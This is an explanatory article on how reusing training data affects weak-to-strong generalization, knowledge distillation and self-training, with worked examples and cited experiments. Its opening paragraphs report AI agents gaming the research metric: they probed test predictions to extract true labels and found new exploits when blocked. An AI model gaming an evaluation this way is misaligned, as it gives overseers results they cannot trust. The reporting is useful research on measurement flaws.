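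The agents found other ways to get the true labels. Some changed their prediction for a single test example and checked whether the PGR went up, which revealed the right answer. On the coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. On the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often the right one. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. They used the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to exploit.

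Such tricks distort PGR much as in-sample labels do. The student benefits from information about the right answers that the weak supervisor doesn't have and people supervising a more capable system wouldn't have either. Giving the student a separate training set removes only one source of this information. A harder test set may not expose the problem. On the mathematics and coding tasks, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the second test set, which was meant to differ from the training data.

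Wen and colleagues also tested two of the agents' methods, both developed on the chat task, on mathematics and code. The better method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code. It relied on the student's own untrained judgement, which was much weaker on code.

Wen and colleagues then applied one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which weak labels are wrong, then corrects them. It had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but here the improvement was 0.5 points, which is within the range of chance. The strong model's preferences were too slight to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they didn't elicit these preferences well, since they only asked the model to choose A or B without any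 reasoning. A high PGR for one pair of small models was a poor predictor of the gain for a large one, though the result doesn't show that the agents' methods can't work at scale.

### The student may already know the task

If the supervisor labels new data, it has not trained on the answers, but the student may still have seen the task during pretraining, which Burns and colleagues call *pretraining leakage*. They think the pretraining data of their GPT-4 models very likely included simple science questions like those in one of their datasets. It also included chess games between good players, written in the same notation as their chess puzzles.

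PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it can be positive even when training made the student worse. Suppose the student in the invented experiment answered 75% of the test questions correctly before fine-tuning and 72% after training on the supervisor's labels for new questions. Its PGR is still 0.40. Something similar happened with chess, where some students trained by much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without fine-tuning.

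People may one day want to draw out knowledge that no human has written down, and Burns and colleagues expect this to be harder than drawing out knowledge that people have written down. They ran their AlexNet experiment partly to address this concern. The students' vision models had never seen a class label, so they could not have learned the task directly, but the students still reached PGRs of 0.42 and 0.58.

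The student seems to need some relevant pretraining. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 154 saved copies of one language model and 317 of another, from different points in their pretraining. They used a smaller model's labels to train each copy to judge which answers were more helpful or less harmful. They used separate data for the true labels, the weak labels and the test.

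For roughly the first 15 copies of the first model, the student didn't outperform its supervisor. Later copies did increasingly well until the improvement levelled off. The students did best when a simple linear classifier could already extract the right answer from the pretrained model's internal features. This was a better guide to student performance than how well the model predicted text.

These results are consistent with pretraining leakage, but also with the more encouraging explanation that pretraining gives the student general concepts, such as harm, without exposing it to the answers. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Yao and colleagues also prove that, for a certain class of difficult tasks, a model with no pretraining fails even when it trains on true labels, so in-sample labels would not help such a student.

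The supervisor's pretraining can also undermine the split. If its pretraining text included a public dataset and its answers, the supervisor may remember answers from both halves. Dividing the dataset before fine-tuning would not prevent this. Wen and colleagues made sure that memorized pretraining data was not enough to solve their tasks.

### New questions aren't necessarily harder questions

When researchers split a dataset at random, the supervisor's new questions are about as difficult as those it trained on, but people supervising more capable systems may face much harder questions.

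Burns and colleagues studied part of this problem by training models on true labels for easy examples only. Chess puzzles have a difficulty rating based on how often people solve them. The researchers trained on puzzles rated below a limit, which ranged from 800 to 1,300 across runs. The models improved on puzzles well above the limit, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more, but on puzzles rated above 2,000 they did no better than before the training.

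Language questions have no such rating, so they defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that reliably got it right. They counted only answers from models that had not trained on the question, because a small model could memorize a hard question and make it look easy. Training on harder questions generally led to higher test accuracy, even with the same number of questions and all correct labels. Small models got worse again when the questions became too hard for them to learn. Large models often did well after training only on easy questions, which is a hopeful sign for very capable student models.

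In these experiments, the easy questions had true labels and the hard ones had none. A human supervisor might label both, and get many of the hard ones wrong. Jeon and colleagues' experiment with corrupted photographs, described earlier, is closer to this situation. Their student often did worse than its supervisor. If the supervisor had labelled the ordinary photographs it trained on, the researchers could not have found this failure.

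A student may also find it easy to copy mistakes on hard questions. If a supervisor is usually right on easy questions and makes the same misjudgements on hard ones, its mistakes follow a pattern, as the errors did when Burns and colleagues changed the labels of the longest examples. A capable student that can tell which questions its supervisor finds hard could learn to answer the easy ones correctly and give the supervisor's answer to the rest.

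## Does distillation suffer when the student reuses the supervisor's training data?

Distillation often doesn't suffer when the student reuses the supervisor's training data. Researchers commonly train the student on these examples, and it still tends to be more accurate than if it were trained on the recorded labels. This works if the supervisor's labels differ from the recorded ones in a useful way. If they are the same, distillation adds nothing, and the student would usually gain more from a large set of new examples.

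### New inputs, then old ones

When Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil compressed models in 2006, they generated new inputs for the supervisor to label. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) reports that their work showed a single small network could match or outperform a supervisor of thousands of simple models.

The supervisor can label new inputs, so they don't need recorded labels, but sometimes its training has used all the available data. *Model Compression with Generative Adversarial Networks* describes reusing the training data in that case as typical but suboptimal. Its remedy, which is close to the 2006 approach, is to use a generative model to produce synthetic examples that resemble the training data, and have the supervisor label those too. This significantly improved students distilled from both neural networks and random forests.

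Reusing the supervisor's training data can help the student even in *self-distillation*, where the student has the same design as its supervisor. The student often does better on new examples than the supervisor did, although it gets no new information about the task and no extra capacity. This is puzzling because a supervisor that has memorized its training data reproduces the recorded labels, and the student could have trained on those directly.

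### How a second round of training can remove noise

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, explain this for kernel ridge regression. This method fits a curve to numerical labels, with a penalty $\lambda$ that discourages complicated curves. If the matrix $K$ records how similar each pair of training inputs is, and $y$ contains the recorded labels, the model's predictions for its own training examples are

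$$\hat{y} = K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

The recorded labels can be split into separate patterns, the eigenvectors of $K$. Each pattern has an eigenvalue $d$, which is high if similar inputs have similar values in that pattern and low if the values jump around. Multiplying a pattern by $K$ is the same as multiplying it by $d$, so training leaves the following share of it:

$$\frac{d}{d+\lambda}$$

The student trains on the shrunken labels, which shrinks each pattern again. Mobahi and colleagues adjust the penalty each time to keep the training error at a chosen level. Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, keep it fixed, which makes the arithmetic easier. With $\lambda = 1$:

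| Pattern | Share left in the supervisor's labels | Share left in the student's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth ($d = 4$) | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Jagged ($d = 0.25$) | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The supervisor keeps four times as much of the smooth pattern as of the jagged one, and for the student this ratio rises to 16. Random noise affects all patterns, while the true function is often mostly smooth, so the second round of training can remove more noise than signal.

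In an invented example, the true function is one smooth pattern with a strength of 5. The recorded labels also contain 50 jagged patterns, each with a strength of 2, that are noise. The supervisor's total squared error on its training examples is $(5-4)^2 + 50 \times 0.4^2 = 9$. The student's is $(5-3.2)^2 + 50 \times 0.08^2 = 3.56$, so the student is much closer to the true function than the labels it trained on. With only one jagged pattern, the supervisor's error would be 1.16 and the student's 3.25, because there is so little noise to remove that the second round mostly weakens the smooth pattern.

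A stronger penalty in the first round would not have the same effect. Shrinking the smooth pattern to 0.64 in one round would require $\lambda = 2.25$, which leaves 0.1 of each jagged pattern instead of 0.04. In the example with 50 noisy patterns, no choice of $\lambda$ brings the supervisor's error below about 5.2.

If $\lambda$ is 0, every share is 1, so the supervisor returns the recorded labels exactly and a student trained on them becomes the same model. Mobahi and colleagues point out that further rounds would keep producing that model. In this setting, a student can gain from reused data only if its supervisor has not completely memorized it.

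People often train the student on a mixture of the supervisor's labels and the recorded ones. Borup and Andersen prove that this weakens the extra shrinkage. With equal weights, the student in the example keeps $0.8 \times (0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.72$ of the smooth pattern and 0.12 of each jagged one. It loses less of the signal but keeps more of the noise, and its total error is 4.84.

Mobahi and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Self-distillation at first raised test accuracy, while accuracy on the recorded training labels fell. Further rounds eventually lowered test accuracy as well.

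### Supervisors that stop training early

Many networks are large enough and trained long enough to fit every recorded label, as a kernel model does when $\lambda$ is 0. Stopping training early can keep their in-sample labels different from the recorded ones.

To see why, suppose the kernel model has no penalty and learns by gradient descent on the squared error, starting from predictions of zero. After $t$ steps with a step size of 0.1, it has learned a share $1-(1-0.1d)^t$ of each pattern, so it learns smooth patterns much sooner than jagged ones.

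Now take a single photograph of a cat that someone has recorded as a dog. Let +1 mean "dog" and −1 mean "cat". Similar photographs mostly show cats, so suppose the smooth pattern contributes −0.8 to this photograph's recorded label. The jagged pattern must then contribute +1.8 to make the total +1. With the same eigenvalues as before, the prediction for this photograph changes as follows:

| Steps | Smooth part | Jagged part | Prediction |
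|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −0.5 (cat) |
| 20 | −0.8 | +0.7 | −0.1 (barely cat) |
| 100 | −0.8 | +1.7 | +0.9 (dog) |

A supervisor that stops after five steps gives the student the right label. One that stops after 100 steps returns the recording error.

Baygorrea and Gomes's digit network went through the same stages. If it had labelled its training images for a student after five passes, it would have produced about a tenth as many wrong labels as the dataset contained. After 200 passes, that advantage was gone. Borup and Andersen describe 2019 work by Dong and colleagues that makes the same argument for stopping early in distillation.

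Stopping early can backfire if the general rule takes longer to learn than the individual answers. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained small transformers on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113). They trained the supervisor on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and saved it at three points. At the first two, it had memorized its training sums but could not yet solve new ones reliably. By the third, it had learned the rule.

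Students then trained on soft labels for some of the supervisor's training sums. With a temperature of 10, which makes the labels much softer, students of the two early supervisors learned to imitate them, and so did no better than them on new sums, even though the students trained five times as long. With a temperature of 0.1, the labels were almost hard, and students with enough examples learned the rule that their supervisors had not. But when the supervisor had learned the rule, students trained on its soft labels at the higher temperature learned it almost at once and from less data.

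### Old and new images in equal numbers

Stanton and colleagues compared reused and new data directly. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 into two halves and trained supervisors on the first. Each supervisor averaged the predictions of one, three or five networks. The students were single networks of the same design. One trained on the supervisor's labels for the first half, one on its labels for the second, and one on both. None trained on the recorded labels.

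The student that reused the supervisor's images was more accurate on test images than the one that trained on new images, but it agreed with its supervisor less often and was less well calibrated. The student that trained on both halves combined the advantages of the other two.

Stanton and colleagues had reason to expect distillation to work better with new images than with the supervisor's training images. A student that matches its supervisor on a random sample of images should also match it on other images from the same source. This doesn't hold for reused images, because the supervisor labels its training images differently from others. The student trained on new images did match the supervisor more closely, but it was no more accurate. Stanton and colleagues' explanation is that the match was still too imperfect for the student to gain the supervisor's accuracy.

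The quality of the labels probably mattered too. Networks of this kind classify almost all of their training images correctly, so the labels for the first half were nearly free of mistakes, while those for the second half contained the supervisor's ordinary errors. If this explains the advantage of reuse, much of that advantage came from the dataset's original labels rather than from the supervisor's ability to generalize, as with in-sample labels in weak-to-strong experiments.

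However, the supervisor did contribute information of its own. In a related experiment, a student was more accurate than its supervisor, a single network of the same design that had trained on the recorded labels. The extra information must have been in the soft labels, even though the networks' predictions on their training images were nearly certain.

A higher temperature makes such information easier to learn. Suppose a network labels a training photograph "cat 99.9%, lynx 0.09%, truck 0.01%". At a temperature of 4, this becomes about "cat 79%, lynx 14%, truck 8%", and the student can learn that the animal looks more like a lynx than a truck. In experiments by Stanton and colleagues, a student taught by three networks did no better than a student taught by one at a temperature of 1, but a temperature of 4 worked well. Smaller networks, which couldn't fit all the training images, gave softer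 labels and needed less correction.

Even the best student in this experiment agreed with its supervisor on only about 85% of test images, so none was a close copy. In other tests, students of an unrelated supervisor often agreed with this supervisor nearly as much as its own students did, presumably because good classifiers give many of the same right answers. Copying is difficult partly because students often fail to match the supervisor even on the images they train on. In one test, a student with the same design as its supervisor agreed with it on 79% of those images after 300 passes through the data and on 83% after 5,000.

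### Many new examples from a supervisor that has memorized

New examples have a bigger advantage when they outnumber the supervisor's training examples. In *Distilling Double Descent*, Cotter, Menon and colleagues (2021) trained very large supervisors until they had memorized their training data, then used them to label a larger, separate set of images.

| Dataset | Supervisor's training images | New images for the student |
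|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16,500 | 33,500 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 72,526 | 531,862 |
| ImageNet | 256,233 | 1,024,934 |

They trained students of many sizes on the new images, some with soft labels and some with hard ones. For comparison, they trained networks of the same sizes on the supervisor's original images with the recorded labels. These networks also show how well students would do if they reused the original images with the supervisor's hard labels, since those labels would be the same as the recorded ones.

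On SVHN and ImageNet, small students did better when trained on the supervisor's labels for new images than on the recorded labels for the original ones, even when the supervisor gave only hard labels. Some of the new labels were wrong, but the benefit of having more images outweighed these errors. Very large networks benefited less because they already did well with the original data.

CIFAR-10 was an exception. Students with hard labels did not do noticeably better than networks trained on the original images, though very small students with soft labels did. This may be because CIFAR-10 had only about twice as many new images as original ones, compared with four times as many on ImageNet and seven on SVHN. Cotter and colleagues instead argue that the extra images had little overfitting to prevent, because even small networks hardly overfitted CIFAR-10. In support of this, they made 10%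 or 20% of the supervisor's training labels wrong, which makes overfitting more harmful. Students with soft labels then had a clear advantage, but the result for hard labels remained doubtful.

These comparisons mostly rest on single training runs. Cotter and colleagues repeated some of the CIFAR-10 runs five times and got similar results.

They also prove a limit on how much worse such a student can be than the best possible classifier. In words,

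$$\text{extra error} \le \text{sampling error} + \text{student's limitations} + \text{supervisor's error}.$$

The sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of new examples, so quadrupling that number halves the error. The supervisor's error can be small even if its probabilities are far too extreme. For example, if a photograph is 70% likely to be a cat, a hard label of "cat" is still the best single answer. A supervisor that has memorized its training data can therefore be useful on new examples without being well calibrated.

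On ImageNet, students learned best from the largest supervisor, although some smaller supervisors gave better probabilities. A student trained on the largest supervisor's hard labels outperformed students trained on soft labels from the two smaller supervisors in the comparison. A supervisor large enough to memorize its training data may therefore be better for labeling new data, but when the student reuses that training data, the supervisor's hard labels are the same as the recorded ones.

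Soft labels were still better than hard labels on all three datasets. As the supervisors got larger, their predictions became almost certain for the training images but not for the test images, so their labels for new images kept some information about which other classes were plausible.

### Facts about examples the student never saw

Soft labels for one training example can reveal what the supervisor memorized about another. In the main experiments by Behrens and Zdeborová, all labels were random, so the supervisor could learn them only by memorizing. The student trained on soft labels for part of this data, and the researchers tested it on the rest, where the inputs gave no information about the correct labels.

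One version used GPT-2, an older language model. The supervisor memorized 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned at random to one of 1,000 classes. A student guessing at random would be right about 0.1% of the time.

| Share of the supervisor's data the student trained on | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

The simplest version of the experiment shows how this is possible. The supervisor is a linear classifier with 1,600 weights that chooses between two classes. It can memorize random labels for about 3,100 examples. Suppose it memorizes 2,000, and the student sees its exact scores for 1,600 of them. Each score is a weighted sum of the example's known inputs, so it gives the student one equation about the supervisor's weights. With 1,600 equations, the student can solve for all 1,600 weights. It then has a copy of the supervisor,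 which reproduces the memorized labels for the other 400 examples. With hard labels for the same 1,600 examples, the student would have learned only the sign of each score.

With larger networks, the student usually recovered only part of what the supervisor had memorized. Temperature made a large difference. A very low temperature turns soft labels into hard labels, and a very high one makes all classes look equally likely. Students did worse when the researchers set the smallest probabilities to zero.

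These experiments show that keeping a sensitive example out of the transfer set doesn't guarantee that the student learns nothing about it. But the datasets were artificial and most students had the same design as their supervisor, so the results don't show how much a student would learn this way from ordinary photographs or text.

### Memorized text in translation and language models

In translation, reusing the supervisor's data can make the student memorize more than it would without a supervisor. Dankers and Raunak (*Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, 2025) trained large translation models for five language pairs, using 12 to 48 million sentence pairs for each. Each model then translated the source sentences it had trained on, and a smaller student trained on these translations as hard labels. For comparison, a second small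 model trained on the original translations from the dataset.

The supervisors reproduced 18.4% of the recorded translations word for word, so only that share appeared in the students' training data. Yet the students reproduced 3.4% more recorded translations than the small models trained on all of them.

The difference was larger for a more worrying kind of memorization, where a model produces the whole recorded translation after reading at most three quarters of the source sentence. One student translated the Polish for "Representation of Trinidad and Tobago" as "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the text it was given didn't mention football. Such cases made up a 57% larger share of the translations reproduced by the students than of those reproduced by the models without a supervisor. The students also got stuck repeating phrases 31% more often.

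Even so, the students translated better overall. They did especially well on source sentences with poor recorded translations, translating them better than both the supervisors and the other small models. The supervisors had already replaced many bad recorded translations with better ones, and the students seem to have filtered out some of the remaining errors. The students also rarely copied translations that the supervisors were unsure about.

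Dankers and Raunak reduced the problems by briefly retraining the supervisor before it produced the labels. They used 500,000 of its own training examples, choosing ones where it was confident and its translation was close to the recorded one. This reduced the students' memorization from partial sentences by about 24% and their repeated phrases by 59%, with little change in translation quality.

Language models gave nearly the opposite result. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a supervisor on a million texts and had a smaller student learn from its probabilities for each next word in the same texts. They counted a text as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens (words or parts of words), continued with exactly the next 50. These are the shares of training texts that each model had memorized:

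| Model family | Student | Small model without a supervisor | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.33% |
| Qwen-3 | 0.26% | 0.86% | 3.45% |
| OLMo-2 | 0.09% | 0.40% | 8.90% |

In all three families, the student also predicted new text better than the small model trained without a supervisor. The supervisors had trained for only three passes and, by this measure, had not memorized most of the texts. Their soft labels on the training texts could therefore still differ from the recorded text in useful ways, as in kernel ridge regression with a penalty above 0.

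Borkar and colleagues suggest that soft labels reduce memorization because they let the student remain uncertain. Ordinary training pushes a small model to give the next word in the training text a high probability, even in passages it can't predict. A student only has to approximate its supervisor's probabilities, and it can spread probability over several words when it fails to match a confident supervisor.

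The student picked up very little of the supervisor's own memorization. Among the Pythia models, the supervisor had memorized 1,955 texts that the small model trained without a supervisor had not, and the student memorized 18 of them. When the student instead trained on continuations the supervisor had written (hard labels), it memorized 50. Its overall memorization rate was again about 0.07%.

The Pythia student memorized 706 texts, nearly all of which the other two models had memorized too. These tended to be simple and predictable. Borkar and colleagues then removed all 706 from the student's training data and retrained it with the same supervisor, which had seen them. The retrained student memorized only four texts, none of them among the 706. So the student mostly needed to train on a text itself to memorize it.

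Compared with ordinary training, hard labels increased memorization in the translation study but reduced it here. The reason isn't clear, since the tasks, models and measures all differed. The supervisors' translations may have been more regular than the recorded ones, and so easier to memorize. The translation students reproduced 35% of their supervisors' translations exactly.

Using separate data doesn't prevent leakage either. Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, split a set of instructions and answers into 5,500 examples for the supervisor and 5,500 for the student, with no duplicates or close matches between them. The students still reproduced 11.35% of the examples their supervisors had memorized, though some of these may have been easy to predict anyway.

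Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify the supervisor's training examples by examining only the student. Each test paired one such example with one the supervisor had never seen, so guessing would be right half the time. Their attacks succeeded between 64% and 83% of the time, depending on the method of distillation. Smaller students leaked less but were less useful.

### When new examples are worth the trouble

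If the student only has to be accurate, the value of new examples depends partly on how good the supervisor is. Stanton and colleagues added synthetic images to the reused CIFAR-100 images. As they added more, the student agreed more often with its supervisor on test images. The extra images made the student less accurate when the supervisor was a single network of the same design, but slightly more accurate when the supervisor was a group of three networks.

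When the supervisor is a single network, a perfect copy can't be better than the supervisor, but a student that reuses the training data can improve on it by departing from it. A group of networks is usually more accurate than a student could become alone, so copying the group more closely is more likely to help. The amount of data may also matter. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that with small datasets, the students that gained most from self-distillation also agreed most with their supervisors.

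Reusing the supervisor's training data is reasonable if the recorded labels are good, new data is scarce and the supervisor's labels are soft. If new data is available, adding it to the old data is usually better than replacing the old data with it, as the CIFAR-100 experiment with two halves suggests. If the supervisor has memorized all its training data and gives hard labels, reuse does no harm compared with ordinary training, but training the supervisor was a waste.

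Reusing the supervisor's training data is a poor choice if many of the recorded labels are wrong and the supervisor has memorized them. The fully trained digit network was more accurate on new images than on its own training images, so new images would have given a student better labels as well as more data. Stopping the supervisor's training earlier would have helped even more.

Reusing the supervisor's training data is also a poor choice if the student has to behave like the supervisor, for example so that people can study a large model through a simpler copy. The student needs to learn how the supervisor labels examples the supervisor wasn't trained on, and the supervisor's labels for its own training data are a poor guide to those labels. If there is no new data, Dao and colleagues' cross-fitting can provide out-of-sample labels for the old examples, though these come from models trained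 on only part of the data.

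## What happens when a model is trained on its own labels again and again?

Self-training often makes a model more accurate in the first round and then stops helping. After that round, the model has been trained on the unlabelled examples with its own guesses as the labels. Its next labels for these examples are therefore in-sample, and it grows more confident in its earlier guesses whether or not they were right.

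### How guesses become training labels

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, described the basic method for a neural network with a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones:

1. Train the network on the labelled examples.
2. For each unlabelled example, take the class the network considers most likely and treat it as the true label.
3. Train on both sets together, minimising
$$\text{average loss on true labels} + \alpha \cdot \text{average loss on pseudo-labels}.$$
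4. Recalculate the pseudo-labels after every update of the weights.

The weight $\alpha$ is zero for the first 100 passes and then rises gradually to 3, so the pseudo-labels don't count while the network is still poor. On the MNIST digits, adding pseudo-labels reduced the test error from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labelled images, and from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100.

According to Lee, a network can learn from its own guesses because training toward the most likely class pushes it to be certain about every unlabelled example. The network can do this most easily when the boundary between two classes runs through a region with few examples. If the classes form separate clusters, the gap between the clusters is also the right place for the boundary.

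Lee measured the network's uncertainty by its entropy, which is zero when all the probability is on one class. The results were for 600 labelled images:

| | Unlabelled images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without pseudo-labels | 0.0349 | 0.0317 |
| Trained with pseudo-labels | 0.0067 | 0.0114 |

Without pseudo-labels, the network trained on neither the test images nor the unlabelled images, and it was about equally uncertain on both. Pseudo-labels reduced its uncertainty to about a third of that level on the test images and a fifth on the unlabelled ones. The network had now trained on the unlabelled images, and it showed the extra confidence that models usually have on their training examples, although it had never received the true labels for those images.

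### Five photographs

In this invented example, a network labels five photographs it wasn't trained on, trains on its own labels until it fits them, and then labels the photographs again. Its mistakes are in bold.

| Photograph | First label | Confidence | Second label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | cat | 95% | cat | 99.9% |
| Dog | dog | 90% | dog | 99.9% |
| Cat | cat | 80% | cat | 99.9% |
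| Hairless cat | **dog** | 70% | **dog** | 99.9% |
| Dog in the snow | **cat** | 55% | **cat** | 99.9% |

The network is right about three photographs both times, but its average confidence rises from 78% to 99.9%. This increase isn't evidence that the labels are right, because training on any labels would have had the same effect. If someone had swapped "cat" and "dog" on all five photographs before training, the network would have ended up equally confident in three wrong answers and two right ones.

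Training the network on its own labels also removes the low confidence that marked its mistakes. The first time, the network was least confident about its two mistakes, so a cut-off at 75% would have removed both. The second time, the same cut-off removes nothing. The network first mislabeled the hairless cat out of ignorance, but now it repeats the wrong label because it memorized it in training.

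Repeated labelling does sometimes correct a wrong guess. In the earlier least squares example, the recorded label was 10, the other examples implied 6, and a leverage of 0.5 gave a prediction of 8. If 8 becomes the new label for that one example and the model trains again, the next prediction is 7, then 6.5, and later predictions keep approaching 6. With a leverage of 0.9, about a third of the original error would remain after ten rounds, and with a leverage of 1, all of it would remain.

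This correction depends on the other labels staying fixed at good values. If we fit a straight line to ten labelled points, use it to label a thousand new points, and refit it to all 1,010, the line doesn't move. It already had the smallest possible squared error on the ten true labels, and it has no error on labels that lie exactly on it. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, make the same point about networks and soft labels. Once the student matches its supervisor exactly, it can learn nothing more from the unlabelled images. A gain has to come from something that makes the student and supervisor differ, such as Lee's hard labels, which turn a 60% guess into a 100% target.

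### Confirmation bias

*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) calls a network's overfitting to its own wrong pseudo-labels *confirmation bias*. The researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10 with true labels for only 500 or 4,000 images. After ten passes over the labelled images, the network gave soft labels to the remaining images, then replaced these labels with its latest predictions after each further pass.

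With 500 true labels, only about one image in each batch of 100 had a true label, so the network spent nearly all its training on its own guesses. Arazo and colleagues tried two changes. One was to put at least 16 images with true labels in every batch. The other was *mixup*, which blends pairs of images and their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of one photograph and 30% of another gets 70% of the first label and 30% of the second. These were the error rates on validation images:

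| | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

A network trained on only the 500 true labels had a test error of 43.6%. Plain pseudo-labelling may well have been worse than ignoring the unlabelled images, though the comparison is loose because the network trained only on true labels also had more varied image augmentation.

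The network became much more certain of its wrong predictions during training, and both changes reduced this. Mixup makes it harder to fit each guess separately, because the network rarely trains on the same blend twice. The true labels keep contradicting the wrong guesses, as the fixed labels did in the least squares example. But with as many as 64 true labels per batch, the error rose to 19.4%, presumably because the network then trained on the same 500 images too often.

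Pseudo-labelling depends heavily on how good the first guesses are. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo-Labeled Auto-Curriculum Learning for Semi-Supervised Keypoint Localization*, report results for finding shoulders, knees and other body parts in photographs of people playing sports. The figures are the percentages of body parts that the network placed close enough to the right spot:

| Share of photographs with true labels | True labels only | With plain pseudo-labelling |
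|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.2 | 37.4 |
| 10% | 45.2 | 42.1 |
| 20% | 55.2 | 48.9 |
| 50% | 62.6 | 64.5 |

Pseudo-labels did harm until half the photographs had true labels. The same happened on a second dataset of people. But pseudo-labels helped slightly from the start on a dataset of birds, where a network trained on 5% of the labels was already right 86% of the time.

### Ways to interrupt the loop

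The most direct remedy is to stop the network from labelling examples it has just trained on. Wang and colleagues split their unlabelled photographs into two fixed halves. In odd rounds, a network trained on the first half and labelled the second, and in even rounds the halves switched roles. A guess can still affect the label its photograph gets two rounds later, but only through a network that never trained on that photograph, so the new label reflects the general rule learned in training without the memorized guess.

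With 5% true labels, this method reached a score of 70.8 on the sports photographs. Without the split it reached 67.1, and Wang and colleagues saw little or no improvement after the first round. The network with the split did better even though it had only half as many unlabelled photographs to train on in each round. This is the clearest evidence that in-sample labels make self-training stall, but it comes from only one dataset.

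Two models can also label data for each other. In classical *co-training*, each model sees different information about the same example. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of web pages, where one model uses the words on a page and the other uses the links that lead to it. The original method assumes that either source is enough to identify the topic and that the two are independent among pages on the same topic. One model's mistakes then look random to the other, and student models are good at filtering out random mistakes. Two copies of a network trained on the same pseudo-labels would not have this advantage. Such copies can agree on every training example and still be wrong, as the networks trained on random labels showed.

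Restarting the student from random weights each round erases the old guesses from its weights, but they remain in its training data. Since networks tend to learn general patterns first, a restarted student may predict different labels in place of some wrong guesses before it memorizes them. If it trains long enough to fit every label, it will reproduce the same guesses. Wang and colleagues restarted their network each round. Xie and colleagues found that starting from scratch sometimes worked better than starting from the supervisor's weights.

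Xie and colleagues relied mainly on noise, which they applied only to the student. Their supervisor labelled clean images with its whole network switched on. The student had to give the same label to an altered version of the image while random parts of its own network were off. They measured ImageNet accuracy with the same network design as supervisor and student:

| | 1.3 million unlabelled images | 130 million unlabelled images |
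|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| Noise on the student only | 83.9% | 85.1% |
| No noise on the unlabelled images | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Noise on both student and supervisor | 83.7% | 84.4% |

(The two columns used different image augmentation, so their starting points differ.)

Xie and colleagues think noise helps because the student learns to give the same answer to different versions of an image. The student, trained with parts of its network switched off, also learns from a stronger supervisor, since a network with all its parts switched on behaves like the average of many partial ones. Adding noise to the supervisor removes some of this advantage. They also checked whether noise helped by preventing the student from memorizing its pseudo-labels, and found that it didn't, because the student hardly overfitted the 130 million images even without noise.

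In their main experiment, Xie and colleagues repeated the process three times with a larger student, and each new supervisor relabelled the same collection of images. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.1% and then to 88.4%, so in-sample relabelling doesn't always stall. But the gains are hard to attribute to relabelling alone, because the first supervisor was a smaller network than the second, and the third round used more unlabelled images per batch. With so many images, the networks may also have memorized so little that their in-sample labels were nearly as independent as labels for new images.

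*Mean Teacher* slows the loop down. A network that trains on its own current predictions can reinforce a mistake immediately. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, instead take the labels from a second network, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the student's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta'_t = a\,\theta'_{t-1} + (1-a)\,\theta_t$$

With $a = 0.999$, each training step contributes only a thousandth of the new average, so a sudden change in the student hardly affects the labels. On photographs of house numbers with 250 true labels, training with the averaged network's labels gave a test error of 4.35%, compared with 9.69% when the network supervised itself directly and 27.77% without unlabelled images. The averaged network has indirectly trained on the same images, so its labels are still in-sample, and a mistake the student makes consistently will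 get into the average too.

Confidence cut-offs are meant to keep wrong guesses out of the training data. In Wang and colleagues' study, the score was 61.0 with no cut-off and 67.4 with a cut-off of 0.7. A schedule of changing cut-offs, chosen by how well the network did on validation data, reached 70.8. Pseudo-labelling with a cut-off works only while the network's confidence still distinguishes right guesses from wrong ones, and the five photographs show how quickly training on a guess can remove that distinction. Other methods combine several remedies, such as *FixMatch* (2020), which uses pseudo-labels with weakly and strongly altered versions of each image.

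More unlabelled data also helps. Tarvainen and Valpola kept 500 true labels and increased the total number of house-number images from about 73,000 to 173,000 and then 573,000. The error fell from 4.18% to 3.02% and then 2.46%. Their network used the same enlarged set throughout. If it had received new images in every round, its pseudo-labels would always have been out-of-sample, and it could not have repeated a memorized guess. It could still have repeated a general mistake, such as labelling hairless cats as dogs, however many new images it received.

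### When can self-training correct a mistake?

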